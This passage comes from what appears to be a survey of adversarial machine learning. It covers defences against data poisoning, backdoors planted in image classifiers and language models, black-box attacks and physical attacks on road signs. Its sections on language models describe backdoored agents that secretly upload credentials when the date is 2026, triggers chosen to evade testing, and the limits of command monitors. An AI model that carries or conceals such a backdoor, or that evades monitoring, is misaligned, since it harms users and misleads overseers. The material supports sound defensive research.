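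Sever's guarantee requires the clean gradients to have variance at most σ² in every direction, at all the weights the learner might choose. If the learner also trains accurately, Sever finds weights at which the gradient of the true average loss has size at most of order σ√q. The average loss is then close to the lowest possible if the loss is convex. For a neural network, the result means only that the loss is nearly flat around the chosen weights, which is also true of some bad solutions.

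The theoretical guarantee for the hinge loss is rather weak. It allows an extra loss of order q^(1/4), which is 0.32 at q = 0.01 ignoring constants, while a classifier with all weights set to zero has a loss of 1. The case for using Sever on spam therefore rests mainly on experiments.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on Enron with 96 variants of the attack that Koh and colleagues had designed. Without poisoning, the error was 3%. At α = 0.01, the worst attack raised Sever's error to 7.34%, while the worst errors of the other defences ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. At α = 0.03, Sever's worst error was 13.53%. Sever missed some poisoned emails because the model classified them correctly by a large enough margin that their hinge loss and gradient were both zero. These emails began to do harm only after Sever had removed other poisoned emails. Adding a third round of filtering kept the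 error to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had caused this problem.

These results are encouraging, but Sever's designers tested it against the most damaging of a set of existing attacks, not a new one built around its gradient scores. They also used the true poisoned fraction to set how many points to remove, and added the third round after studying the failures. An adaptive attacker might find points that evade removal for longer.

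Their drug-design test used linear regression to predict protein activity from 410 measurements. The attack was meant to drive every weight to zero, so that the model would make the same prediction for every compound. With 10% corrupt data, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 without corruption. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter when the attack was designed to evade them, because they removed mainly good points and left the bad ones with more influence. With very little poison, all the filters brought the error below 1.23, apparently by removing a few natural outliers.

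### Voting among models trained on separate data

A small error in a model's parameters can still change a prediction that matters to an attacker. Suppose a linear classifier uses an estimated mean as its weights, and the estimate is off by 0.056. For an input of length 100 that points in the direction of the error, the score changes by 5.6. The 2017 bound on the average loss has a similar limitation.

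*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies each prediction separately. The method splits the training set into k parts and trains a separate model on each. To classify an input, it runs all k models and returns the label with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each training point to a part using only the point itself, so adding a point can't move any other point to a different part. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by k and uses the remainder.

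Inserting or deleting a point changes one part of the training data, and so at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 models cast 700 votes for "frog", 200 for "truck" and 100 for other labels. Each poisoned point can turn at most one "frog" vote into a "truck" vote, which narrows the 500-vote gap by 2. After 249 insertions, "frog" still leads by at least 451 to 449. A 250th could produce a tie, so the certificate covers 249 points, or 250 if ties go to "frog". Altering a point counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the certificate covers 124 altered points.

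The proof holds for any poisoned points, however the attacker chose them, and needs no filter, convex loss or assumption about the distribution of the data. It does require the same training data to produce exactly the same model every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the images before training and fix the random numbers used in training. Exact copies of a poisoned image would all go to the same part and change only one vote, but an attacker could vary the copies slightly to spread them out.

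The main drawback is that each model learns from very little data. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Number of models | Average training images per model | Accuracy without poisoning | Points tolerated for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
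| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 55.90% | 4 |

A model trained on twenty images of digits is right only about half the time, but 3,000 such models are accurate when they vote together. CIFAR-10 is harder: even with only 50 models, voting gives 70% accuracy, compared with roughly 95% for a good network trained on all the images, and the median certificate covers only nine of the 50,000 training points.

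If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels. Levine and Feizi used this to certify half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with 89.02% accuracy when no labels were changed. On the MNIST 1s and 7s, a special version certified 95.5% of test digits against changes to 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels. These gains depend on the assumption that the attacker cannot tamper with the images, so the figures do not apply to an attacker who can add new ones.

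### Reusing data to get a tighter certificate

The certificate counts each poisoned point as switching a vote away from the right label, even though the affected model may already have been wrong. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, reduced this overcounting by dividing the data into kd smaller parts and training kd models, each on d of the parts. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data, but each training point now affects d models.

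Suppose a poisoned point reaches four models, three voting "frog" and one already voting "truck". The point can narrow the gap by at most six votes, whereas the original certificate in effect allows for eight. The defender does not know where the attacker will put the poison, so the new certificate adds up the most damaging possibilities, but these often do less damage than the original certificate allows for.

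With d = 32, the share of CIFAR-10 test images that were correctly classified and certified against ten points rose from 46.44% to 50.31%. The equivalent share rose from 77.12% to 80.17% on MNIST, against 300 points, and from 30.19% to 34.96% on GTSRB, against 15 points. Accuracy without poisoning hardly changed. However, the CIFAR-10 defence needed 1,600 models instead of 50. Training them would take about 40 hours on one graphics processor at the 1.5 minutes per model that Levine and Feizi reported, and every prediction requires running all of them.

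These shares slightly understate the accuracy that a single attack would leave, because the attacker may need different poisoned points for each test image. Wang and colleagues measured the difference for one inserted or deleted point. With the original method and 50 models on CIFAR-10, 67.85% of test images were individually certified, while the guaranteed accuracy over the whole test set was 68.79%. Calculating this for larger attacks would take much more computation.

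Better voting schemes may not improve these guarantees much. If a learner needs n examples to predict well, N training examples are enough to train about N/n models, and the number of poisoned points that the vote can withstand grows with that ratio. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit for all defences, under which both voting methods are optimal up to a constant factor when they use the most data-efficient learner. If the conjecture is right, much larger certificates will require learners that need fewer examples.

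### What each guarantee covers

| Method | What it limits | Attacker's budget | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral filtering or weighting | Error in an estimated mean | A small fraction of the points | Gaussian clean data for the best rate; limited variance for a weaker one |
| List of candidates | Error of the best candidate's parameters | A fraction, which may be a majority | Limited variance in the clean data or their gradients, and a suitably curved loss |
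| Resilient subset | Error in an estimated mean | Less than half of the points | Deleting a few clean points barely moves the mean; computing time may be exponential |
| Sever | Average loss if the loss is convex, otherwise only its gradient | A small fraction of the points | Limited variance in the clean gradients |
| Partition and vote | Change in one prediction | A number of points, which differs between inputs | Repeatable training |

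Guarantees stated as a fraction of the data and as a number of points can imply very different levels of protection. Nine points are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, far less than the 3% in the Gaussian example, but the voting certificate guarantees that a specific answer will not change, so it also applies to an attacker who targets only one input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also covers backdoor attacks, as long as the trigger does not work on models trained on clean data.

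The experiments described here used small models. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on linear regression and support vector machines, and both voting papers used a small convolutional network. Applying Sever directly to a large language model would require comparing the gradients of all the training examples, and each gradient would have as many entries as the model has parameters. Voting would require training many language models, each on a fraction of the data, and running all of them for every answer. The certificate also counts votes for a fixed set of labels, so it would suit classification better than text generation.

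## Targeted and backdoor poisoning, from image classifiers to language models

Indiscriminate poisoning raises a model's overall error, so a trusted test set can reveal it. Targeted poisoning aims at chosen inputs and backdoor poisoning aims at inputs that carry a trigger, and both leave average accuracy almost unchanged. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines a separate measure for each of the attacker's two goals. Clean performance, which is all that ordinary testing measures, is how well the model does on ordinary inputs. The attack success rate is how often the model does what the attacker wants on the chosen or triggered inputs.

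### When the trigger is a common word

If a fraction r of the test inputs meets the attacker's condition, and the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one on a fraction s of those inputs, measured accuracy falls by r × s. The drop is at most 0.01 percentage points for one target among 10,000 test images, and zero for a trigger that never occurs in the test set.

Suppose a poisoned spam filter accepts any email containing the word "meeting". If 5% of the spam in the test set contains that word, the filter misses up to 5 percentage points more spam than before, and a tester would notice. If the trigger is "theodolite" and only one spam email in 100,000 contains it, a tester wouldn't notice. The two cases differ only in degree, because a backdoored model with a common enough trigger is a model that does badly on a large class of inputs.

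A backdoor can escape testing if its trigger is rare in the test data, even if the trigger is common in use. Two recent experiments exploited this. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used file paths containing a company's name as the trigger. Such paths are common on that company's computers but unlikely in a public benchmark. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, used the year 2026 in the system date, so every request made during 2026 would set off the backdoor, but a test run with an earlier date would not. Neither attacker has to alter the input, so these backdoors are exceptions to the rule of Vassilev and colleagues that backdoor poisoning requires control of both training and test data.

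### Early attacks on image classifiers

The best-known early backdoors are in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker is a company or website that trains a network for someone else and can change anything about the training, which is more power than most attackers in this field have. But the attacker mainly poisons the data, by stamping a trigger on training images and giving them false labels.

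On MNIST the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary digits. For each of the 90 pairs of original digit and attacker's label, the error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network assigned the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of triggered digits. A detector for American traffic signs classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed limit signs. Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

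Average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3% with the yellow trigger, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the average was 87.1%, and accuracy on speed limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. A tester who looked at each class separately might therefore have become suspicious.

The three-word spam filter shows why a backdoor can leave ordinary behaviour unchanged. Suppose the filter has a fourth input that equals 1 if an odd string of characters appears in the email and 0 otherwise, with a weight that starts at zero. The gradient of the hinge loss with respect to a weight is −y times the input, so clean emails, which never contain the string, don't change this weight. At a step size of 0.1, a spam email that contains the string and is falsely labelled "legitimate" lowers it by 0.1. The poisoned emails also change the weights of the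 three words, but clean emails can reverse those changes. After seven poisoned emails the fourth weight is −0.7, enough to outweigh the example email's score of 0.6. The filter now accepts that email if the string is added and still blocks it otherwise.

False labels can expose a poisoning attack if someone checks the data. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that doesn't need them. The attacker supplies normal-looking images that an honest person would label correctly, and the network trained on them misclassifies one particular test image. A single poisoned image was enough when the victim adapted an existing network to a new task, but the attack took about 50 when the victim trained the whole network.

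*MetaPoison* (2020) calls this approach feature collision. A network's later layers turn an image into a list of features, and two pictures that look different to people can have nearly the same features. If a slightly altered picture of a frog has almost the same features as a particular photograph of a truck, a network that learns to label the first "frog" will probably label the second "frog" too. The attack relies on the same weakness as adversarial examples, since a change that people overlook greatly alters the image's features.

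The first clean-label attacks assumed complete knowledge of the victim's network. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, produced poisoned images that also worked on networks the attacker had not seen. *MetaPoison* then reported the first successful clean-label attacks on deep networks trained from random starting weights. Neural networks are still hard to poison indiscriminately, as the small losses measured by Lu and colleagues show, but they are evidently vulnerable to attacks on a single input, and also to backdoors. In *Checkerboard* (2026), a single correctly labelled image among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 planted a backdoor that worked 74.41% of the time, and 95.87% of the time when the trigger was strengthened at test time.

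### How outsiders gained access to training data

Hundreds of papers on poisoning studied the effects of false training data, assuming that an attacker could get it into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could do so. By then the largest datasets held billions of items collected from the web, too many to check by hand.

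Several large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes years after the list was compiled. Some domain names expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one controls what its addresses deliver. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for a year. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired by then.

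They bought a few such domains for each dataset and logged the requests without delivering any altered pictures. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. To test the effect of such poisoning, they trained a model that matches images with text on a private copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a filter for explicit images flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

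Text has a similar problem. Developers train models on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a fixed schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the snapshot reaches that article stays in the training data for good. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict that moment well enough to time a malicious edit.

They warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six adopted the recommended integrity checks. The maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, and the user discards any download whose hash doesn't match. For Wikipedia, they proposed saving articles to the snapshot in random order, or keeping edits out of it until moderators have had time to revert the bad ones. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

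One reason may be the amount of data that would be lost. Websites often resize and re-encode their pictures, and a strict hash check would discard every picture that had changed. Carlini and colleagues found that about 183 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M had changed by August 2022, apparently for harmless reasons in the cases they examined. A matching hash also shows only that a picture hasn't changed since it was collected, so it doesn't protect against poison that was already on the site.

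### The 250-document experiments

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning on much smaller sets of examples then turns it into an assistant. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining let the attacker control a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, which would be a lot to plant.

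Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about twenty tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computation efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half as many and twice as many tokens, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

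Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured its effect by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

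In a second set of tests, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Each sample was less effective when many were packed into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

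Fine-tuning gave the same result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. They fitted a formula to these results that puts the success rate at 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β) for β poisoned examples in a dataset of n. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so the required share falls from 3% to 0.034%. They note that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is unreliable outside the range they tested.

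"Near-constant" means constant for a given way of training. In an experiment that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

The experiments did not test a realistic course of later safety training, a pretrained model above 13 billion parameters, or, in pretraining, any behaviour more useful to an attacker than producing gibberish or switching languages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the result does not by itself prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data. Access to the training data looks like a smaller obstacle. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, equivalent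 to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset.

### Poison as a number and as a fraction

Steinhardt and colleagues derived a bound on average loss in which poison adds at most the poisoned fraction α times the worst loss on a permitted point. For the 13-billion-parameter model, α is 0.0000016, so this term is close to zero unless the worst loss is enormous. The theory covers only models with convex losses, but nothing in the new results contradicts it. Such a bound limits the average loss on ordinary text, and the poisoned models still wrote normal text when the trigger was absent.

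Clean training data counteract an attempt to raise a model's overall error more than an attempt to plant a narrow trigger. To make a spam filter block legitimate mail in general, the poison has to outweigh the clean examples on the kind of input that the clean data cover best, so the outcome depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean data. A rare trigger does not occur in the clean data, so no clean example counteracts it. For logistic regression, Lu and colleagues showed that an attacker needs a poisoned fraction of at least c/0.28, where c measures how strongly the clean data pull the target weights back towards zero. If the target is the clean model plus a weight on an input that is zero in every clean email, the clean data exert no pull and c is 0.

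The poisoned fraction can still matter for a backdoor if something other than clean data pulls the weights back. If the four-input filter trains to the exact minimum of its average loss plus the usual penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², the trigger weight settles where the pull of the poisoned emails equals the pull of the penalty. Its size is then q/λ, where q is the poisoned share of all the emails. With λ = 0.01, a trigger weight larger than 0.6 requires a poisoned share above 0.6%, which is 6 emails in a thousand but 6,000 in a million. Without the penalty, and with a single pass through the data, seven emails were enough regardless of how much clean mail lay between them. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text once, so the second case is probably the closer analogy. But if the effect of poison fades during long stretches of clean text, the required number of poisoned examples should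 eventually grow with the dataset.

The 2026 experiments support measuring poisoning by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but they also show that no single threshold applies everywhere. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to act as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands. Over 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples planted the backdoor, and the outcome did not depend consistently on the poisoned share.

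| What the trigger sets off | Where the poison entered | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| An output chosen by the attacker (*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*) | Fine-tuning of a small add-on to a model | Between 10 and 25 |
| A switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Between 50 and 90 |
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | Between 100 and 250 |
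| A hidden upload of the user's credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | At least 750, more often about 1,000 |
| A harmful command (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining, followed by clean fine-tuning | 2,500 documents gave 1.4% success |

The figures in the first row, from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), rest on a single random seed. Success rose from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. The rows differ in model, learning rate and standard of success as well as in the complexity of the behaviour, so they can't show whether more complicated behaviour takes more poison. The comparison also depends on whether poison is counted in documents or tokens. The 2,500 documents in the last row contain about 500,000 tokens in total, not much more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

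Hu and colleagues report the strongest evidence against the idea that a small, constant number of poisoned documents is enough. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents, one of their models produced the harmful command on 20.0% of triggered prompts. At a tenth of that amount the rate fell to 0.8%, and at 2,500 documents it was 1.4%. Each rate comes from a single run, and the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise. The study counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate per attempt is lower.

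The ratio of poisoned to clean data also affects whether a backdoor stays hidden. Among the models in which Pallakonda and colleagues successfully planted a backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones ran the malicious command almost only when the trigger was present. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The others also ran the command on ordinary requests, which makes a backdoor easy to find. An attacker therefore needs a minimum number of poisoned examples to teach the behaviour and enough clean examples to confine it to the trigger.

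Poisoning can also make a model repeat false information without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in a popular dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. The share of false text on a given topic probably matters in this kind of attack, because the training data also contain correct statements about the same treatments, which counteract the false ones. The 250-document result is therefore little guide to how much false text is needed.

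### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A developer trains a model further before releasing it, and users may adapt it again. Gu and colleagues found that their backdoors could survive such retraining. When a user retrained the last layers of their backdoored American traffic sign network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% on ordinary signs and 70.2% on those with the trigger.

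Souly and colleagues review two studies from 2024 that give mixed evidence on whether backdoors in language models survive later training. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor planted in pretraining to make the model produce gibberish survived later fine-tuning, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived safety training and were more likely to survive in larger models, but they planted these backdoors by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

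In Souly and colleagues' tests, continued pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly. Training directly against the behaviour, using examples without the trigger in which a question in German receives an answer in English, worked much faster. Between 50 and 100 of these examples sharply cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and somewhat longer training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. The defender in this test needed to know what the backdoor would make the model do, but not what the trigger was.

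In the fullest test so far, Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, including 0.1% poisoned data. They then turned the models into agents through three stages of clean training: imitation of good examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. With a file path as the trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The rate was low before the first stage because the model had not yet learned the format in which users would address it, so testing only the pretrained model would have missed the backdoor.

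Training on clean data that never bring up the planted behaviour does little to change it, much as clean emails never move the trigger weight in the filter. This may explain why Hu and colleagues saw a backdoor persist while Souly and colleagues could remove theirs. Still, the result depended heavily on the trigger and on how the attacker wrote the documents. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the final rate was 10.5%, and with a different style of document it was zero. With the file path trigger, success also rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. If that trend continues, larger models will be more exposed, but the models tested had only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a narrow range from which to predict results for the largest models.

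### Finding a backdoor

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, sort defences by whether they act on the data before training, on the training itself or on the finished model. If an attack needs a threshold number of poisoned documents, a data filter can stop it without catching nearly all of them, contrary to what Hu and colleagues argue. In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents worked and 100 did not, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have stopped the attack. An attacker who expected this filter could plant 625 documents, but would need 25,000 against one that caught 99%. Every improvement in the filter forces the attacker to plant more documents, provided that they remain recognisable, which is less likely when the poison is ordinary prose with an ordinary trigger.

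Testing the finished model is also difficult, because a tester who guesses the trigger almost correctly may see nothing. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues compared four ways to detect their backdoored agent, which secretly uploaded credentials on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and never mentioned it in its replies. Standard benchmarks for safe behaviour did not distinguish it from a clean model. An audit of the weights did, but the auditor must first train a clean model by the same procedure, which is feasible for a large model repository but not for an ordinary user.

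Anyone who has the weights can instead run the model at a high temperature, which makes its choices more random. The backdoor then sometimes activates without its trigger, in about 1.3% of conversations for one model. An attacker can partly suppress this with extra reinforcement learning, after which the rate was about 0.7%, though the ranges of the two estimates overlap.

The attacker here publishes the model and so can poison as much of the training data as possible without breaking the backdoor. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested defences with at most about 5% of the data poisoned, which is a realistic limit for an outside attacker but not for a dishonest publisher.

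The most practical of the four methods checks each command before it runs, without examining the model's internals. A small classifier screens every command, and a language model reads the conversation to judge the ones that look dangerous. This monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. However, all the malicious commands in the test were the same upload in different conversations, so the result does not show how well the monitor would catch others. This kind of monitor also needs an action to inspect, so it would not catch a model that gives false medical advice.

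## Attacks on systems in use

In most of the attacks described so far, researchers controlled the model. They had its weights or could train a close copy, and they fed in exact pixel values or training points. A criminal trying to get past someone else's spam filter usually lacks this access and control, and may have an easier way to get what they want. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial machine learning.

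### Fooling a remote model through a substitute

An attacker can do without the weights. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who can only submit inputs and read the labels that come back. The attack works as follows:

1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Submit them to the target and record its labels.
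3. Train a local network, the substitute, on these labels.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the substitute's output for the target's label.
5. Return to the second step with the enlarged set, for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Attack the substitute with the fast gradient sign method and submit the results to the target.

Biggio and colleagues used a substitute against their PDF detector in 2013, but they trained it on separately collected files, whereas here the attacker makes most of the training images. The fourth step looks for inputs where the substitute's output is changing, because the attacker learns most about the target's boundary from labels there. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. The training set doubles each round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds.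 The last step depends on transfer, which works because models trained for the same task tend to rely on the same patterns.

The targets were classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which trained models on data that customers uploaded. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the altered MNIST digits, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%, although each classified at least 92% of ordinary digits correctly. The attacks on Amazon and Google took 800 queries each. Amazon's model was a form of logistic regression. The attack doesn't need the substitute and the target to be the same kind of model (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016, *Transferability in Machine Learning*).

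The substitute can be a poor classifier. One whose training began with digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad got only 67.0% of the MNIST test digits right, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it.

Attacking through a substitute also gets around gradient masking, because the substitute has usable gradients even if the target does not. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on fast gradient sign examples of size 0.15 and attacked it at 0.3. The direct attack succeeded 10.12% of the time, while the attack through a substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. Training at 0.3 held both rates to about 1%, but the test used only one-step attacks.

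In these demonstrations, researchers attacked models they had created for the purpose, on an easy dataset and with a large ε of 0.3, and no customer's product failed. But the services hid their methods, so the results are good evidence that secrecy alone protects a model poorly if anyone can query it freely.

Many systems don't let attackers freely collect labels by querying them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning models at the bottom. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which message triggered it or collect the labels needed to train a substitute model. Papernot and colleagues had suggested spreading queries over several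 accounts, which would make the queries harder to detect but would not shorten the delay.

### Photographs of printed images

A camera is another obstacle for the attacker, who no longer sets the pixel values. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the pictures and gave them to Inception v3. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light and did nothing to help the changes survive being printed and photographed.

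They compared three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, a version that repeated it in small steps, and one that took small steps towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. The table gives the share of successful digital attacks that still caused an error after the images were printed and photographed, with ε in brightness steps out of 255. Each figure comes from 102 randomly chosen images, less any whose photographs could not be cropped.

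| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 38.9% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Small steps | 28.3% | 47.6% | 47.9% | 59.6% |
| Small steps towards the least likely label | 17.9% | 9.7% | 13.7% | 27.8% |

The crudest of the three attacks survived printing and photography best, although it is the weakest on a computer. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the other methods' finer patterns, which printing and photography easily destroy. The stepwise attacks survived even less often on images chosen because the digital attack had worked on them with high confidence. At ε = 16, the attack aimed at the least likely label survived on only 12.5% of these images.

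In the test where the attack survived best, the network correctly classified 79.8% of the unaltered photographs and 36.4% of the altered ones, so some of its errors were not caused by the attack. The attacker also had the network's weights. In a separate demonstration, a few of the printed images fooled a phone app that used a different model, but Kurakin and colleagues reported no success rate.

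*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images. This time the simple attacks failed because printing destroyed their changes, and the network labelled the photographs correctly. The paper then fitted the attack to the printer and camera. It computed the loss from the network's output for the photographed image, then used the gradient to adjust the digital image as though the two were the same. Accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases, with changes of between 2 and 16 brightness steps. Six images are too few for a reliable success rate, but the test suggests that attackers do much better when they can test on the real equipment.

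### Patches and road signs

Small changes to every pixel work better on a printed picture than on an object in the street. An adversarial patch covers only part of the scene, but the attacker can change that part as much as they like, so a camera is more likely to pick up the change. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards*, credit Brown and colleagues with introducing the idea.

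Road signs became the favourite target. One early paper argued that moving cars were in little danger, since the distance and angle to a sign keep changing. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, researchers responded with Robust Physical Perturbations, a method for making changes designed to withstand such variation, and fooled sign classifiers at high rates in drive-by tests. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using printed signs under real driving conditions, though this too was a demonstration by researchers.

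In the broadest test on commercial cars, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tried published attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. It tested four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Because the cars' software is secret, the researchers designed the attacks against public sign-recognition models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks designed on one model and tried on another. The gap probably isn't due to poor reproduction of the attacks, since the reproduced versions worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the public models.

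In the two successful cases, the attack hid the sign every time. So a car on sale could be fooled reliably, but success on one model was weak evidence that an attack would work on another.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. Once a car's system has detected a sign, it stores the sign and its position until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, the attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, the sign stays hidden with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it about an 88% chance overall.

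When Wang and colleagues allowed for this memory, some hiding attacks that had been reported to succeed 50% to 90% of the time succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Their road tests covered only hiding attacks, so the low rate of 6.67% does not apply to false signs, which should be easier to plant.

### Why not knock the sign over?

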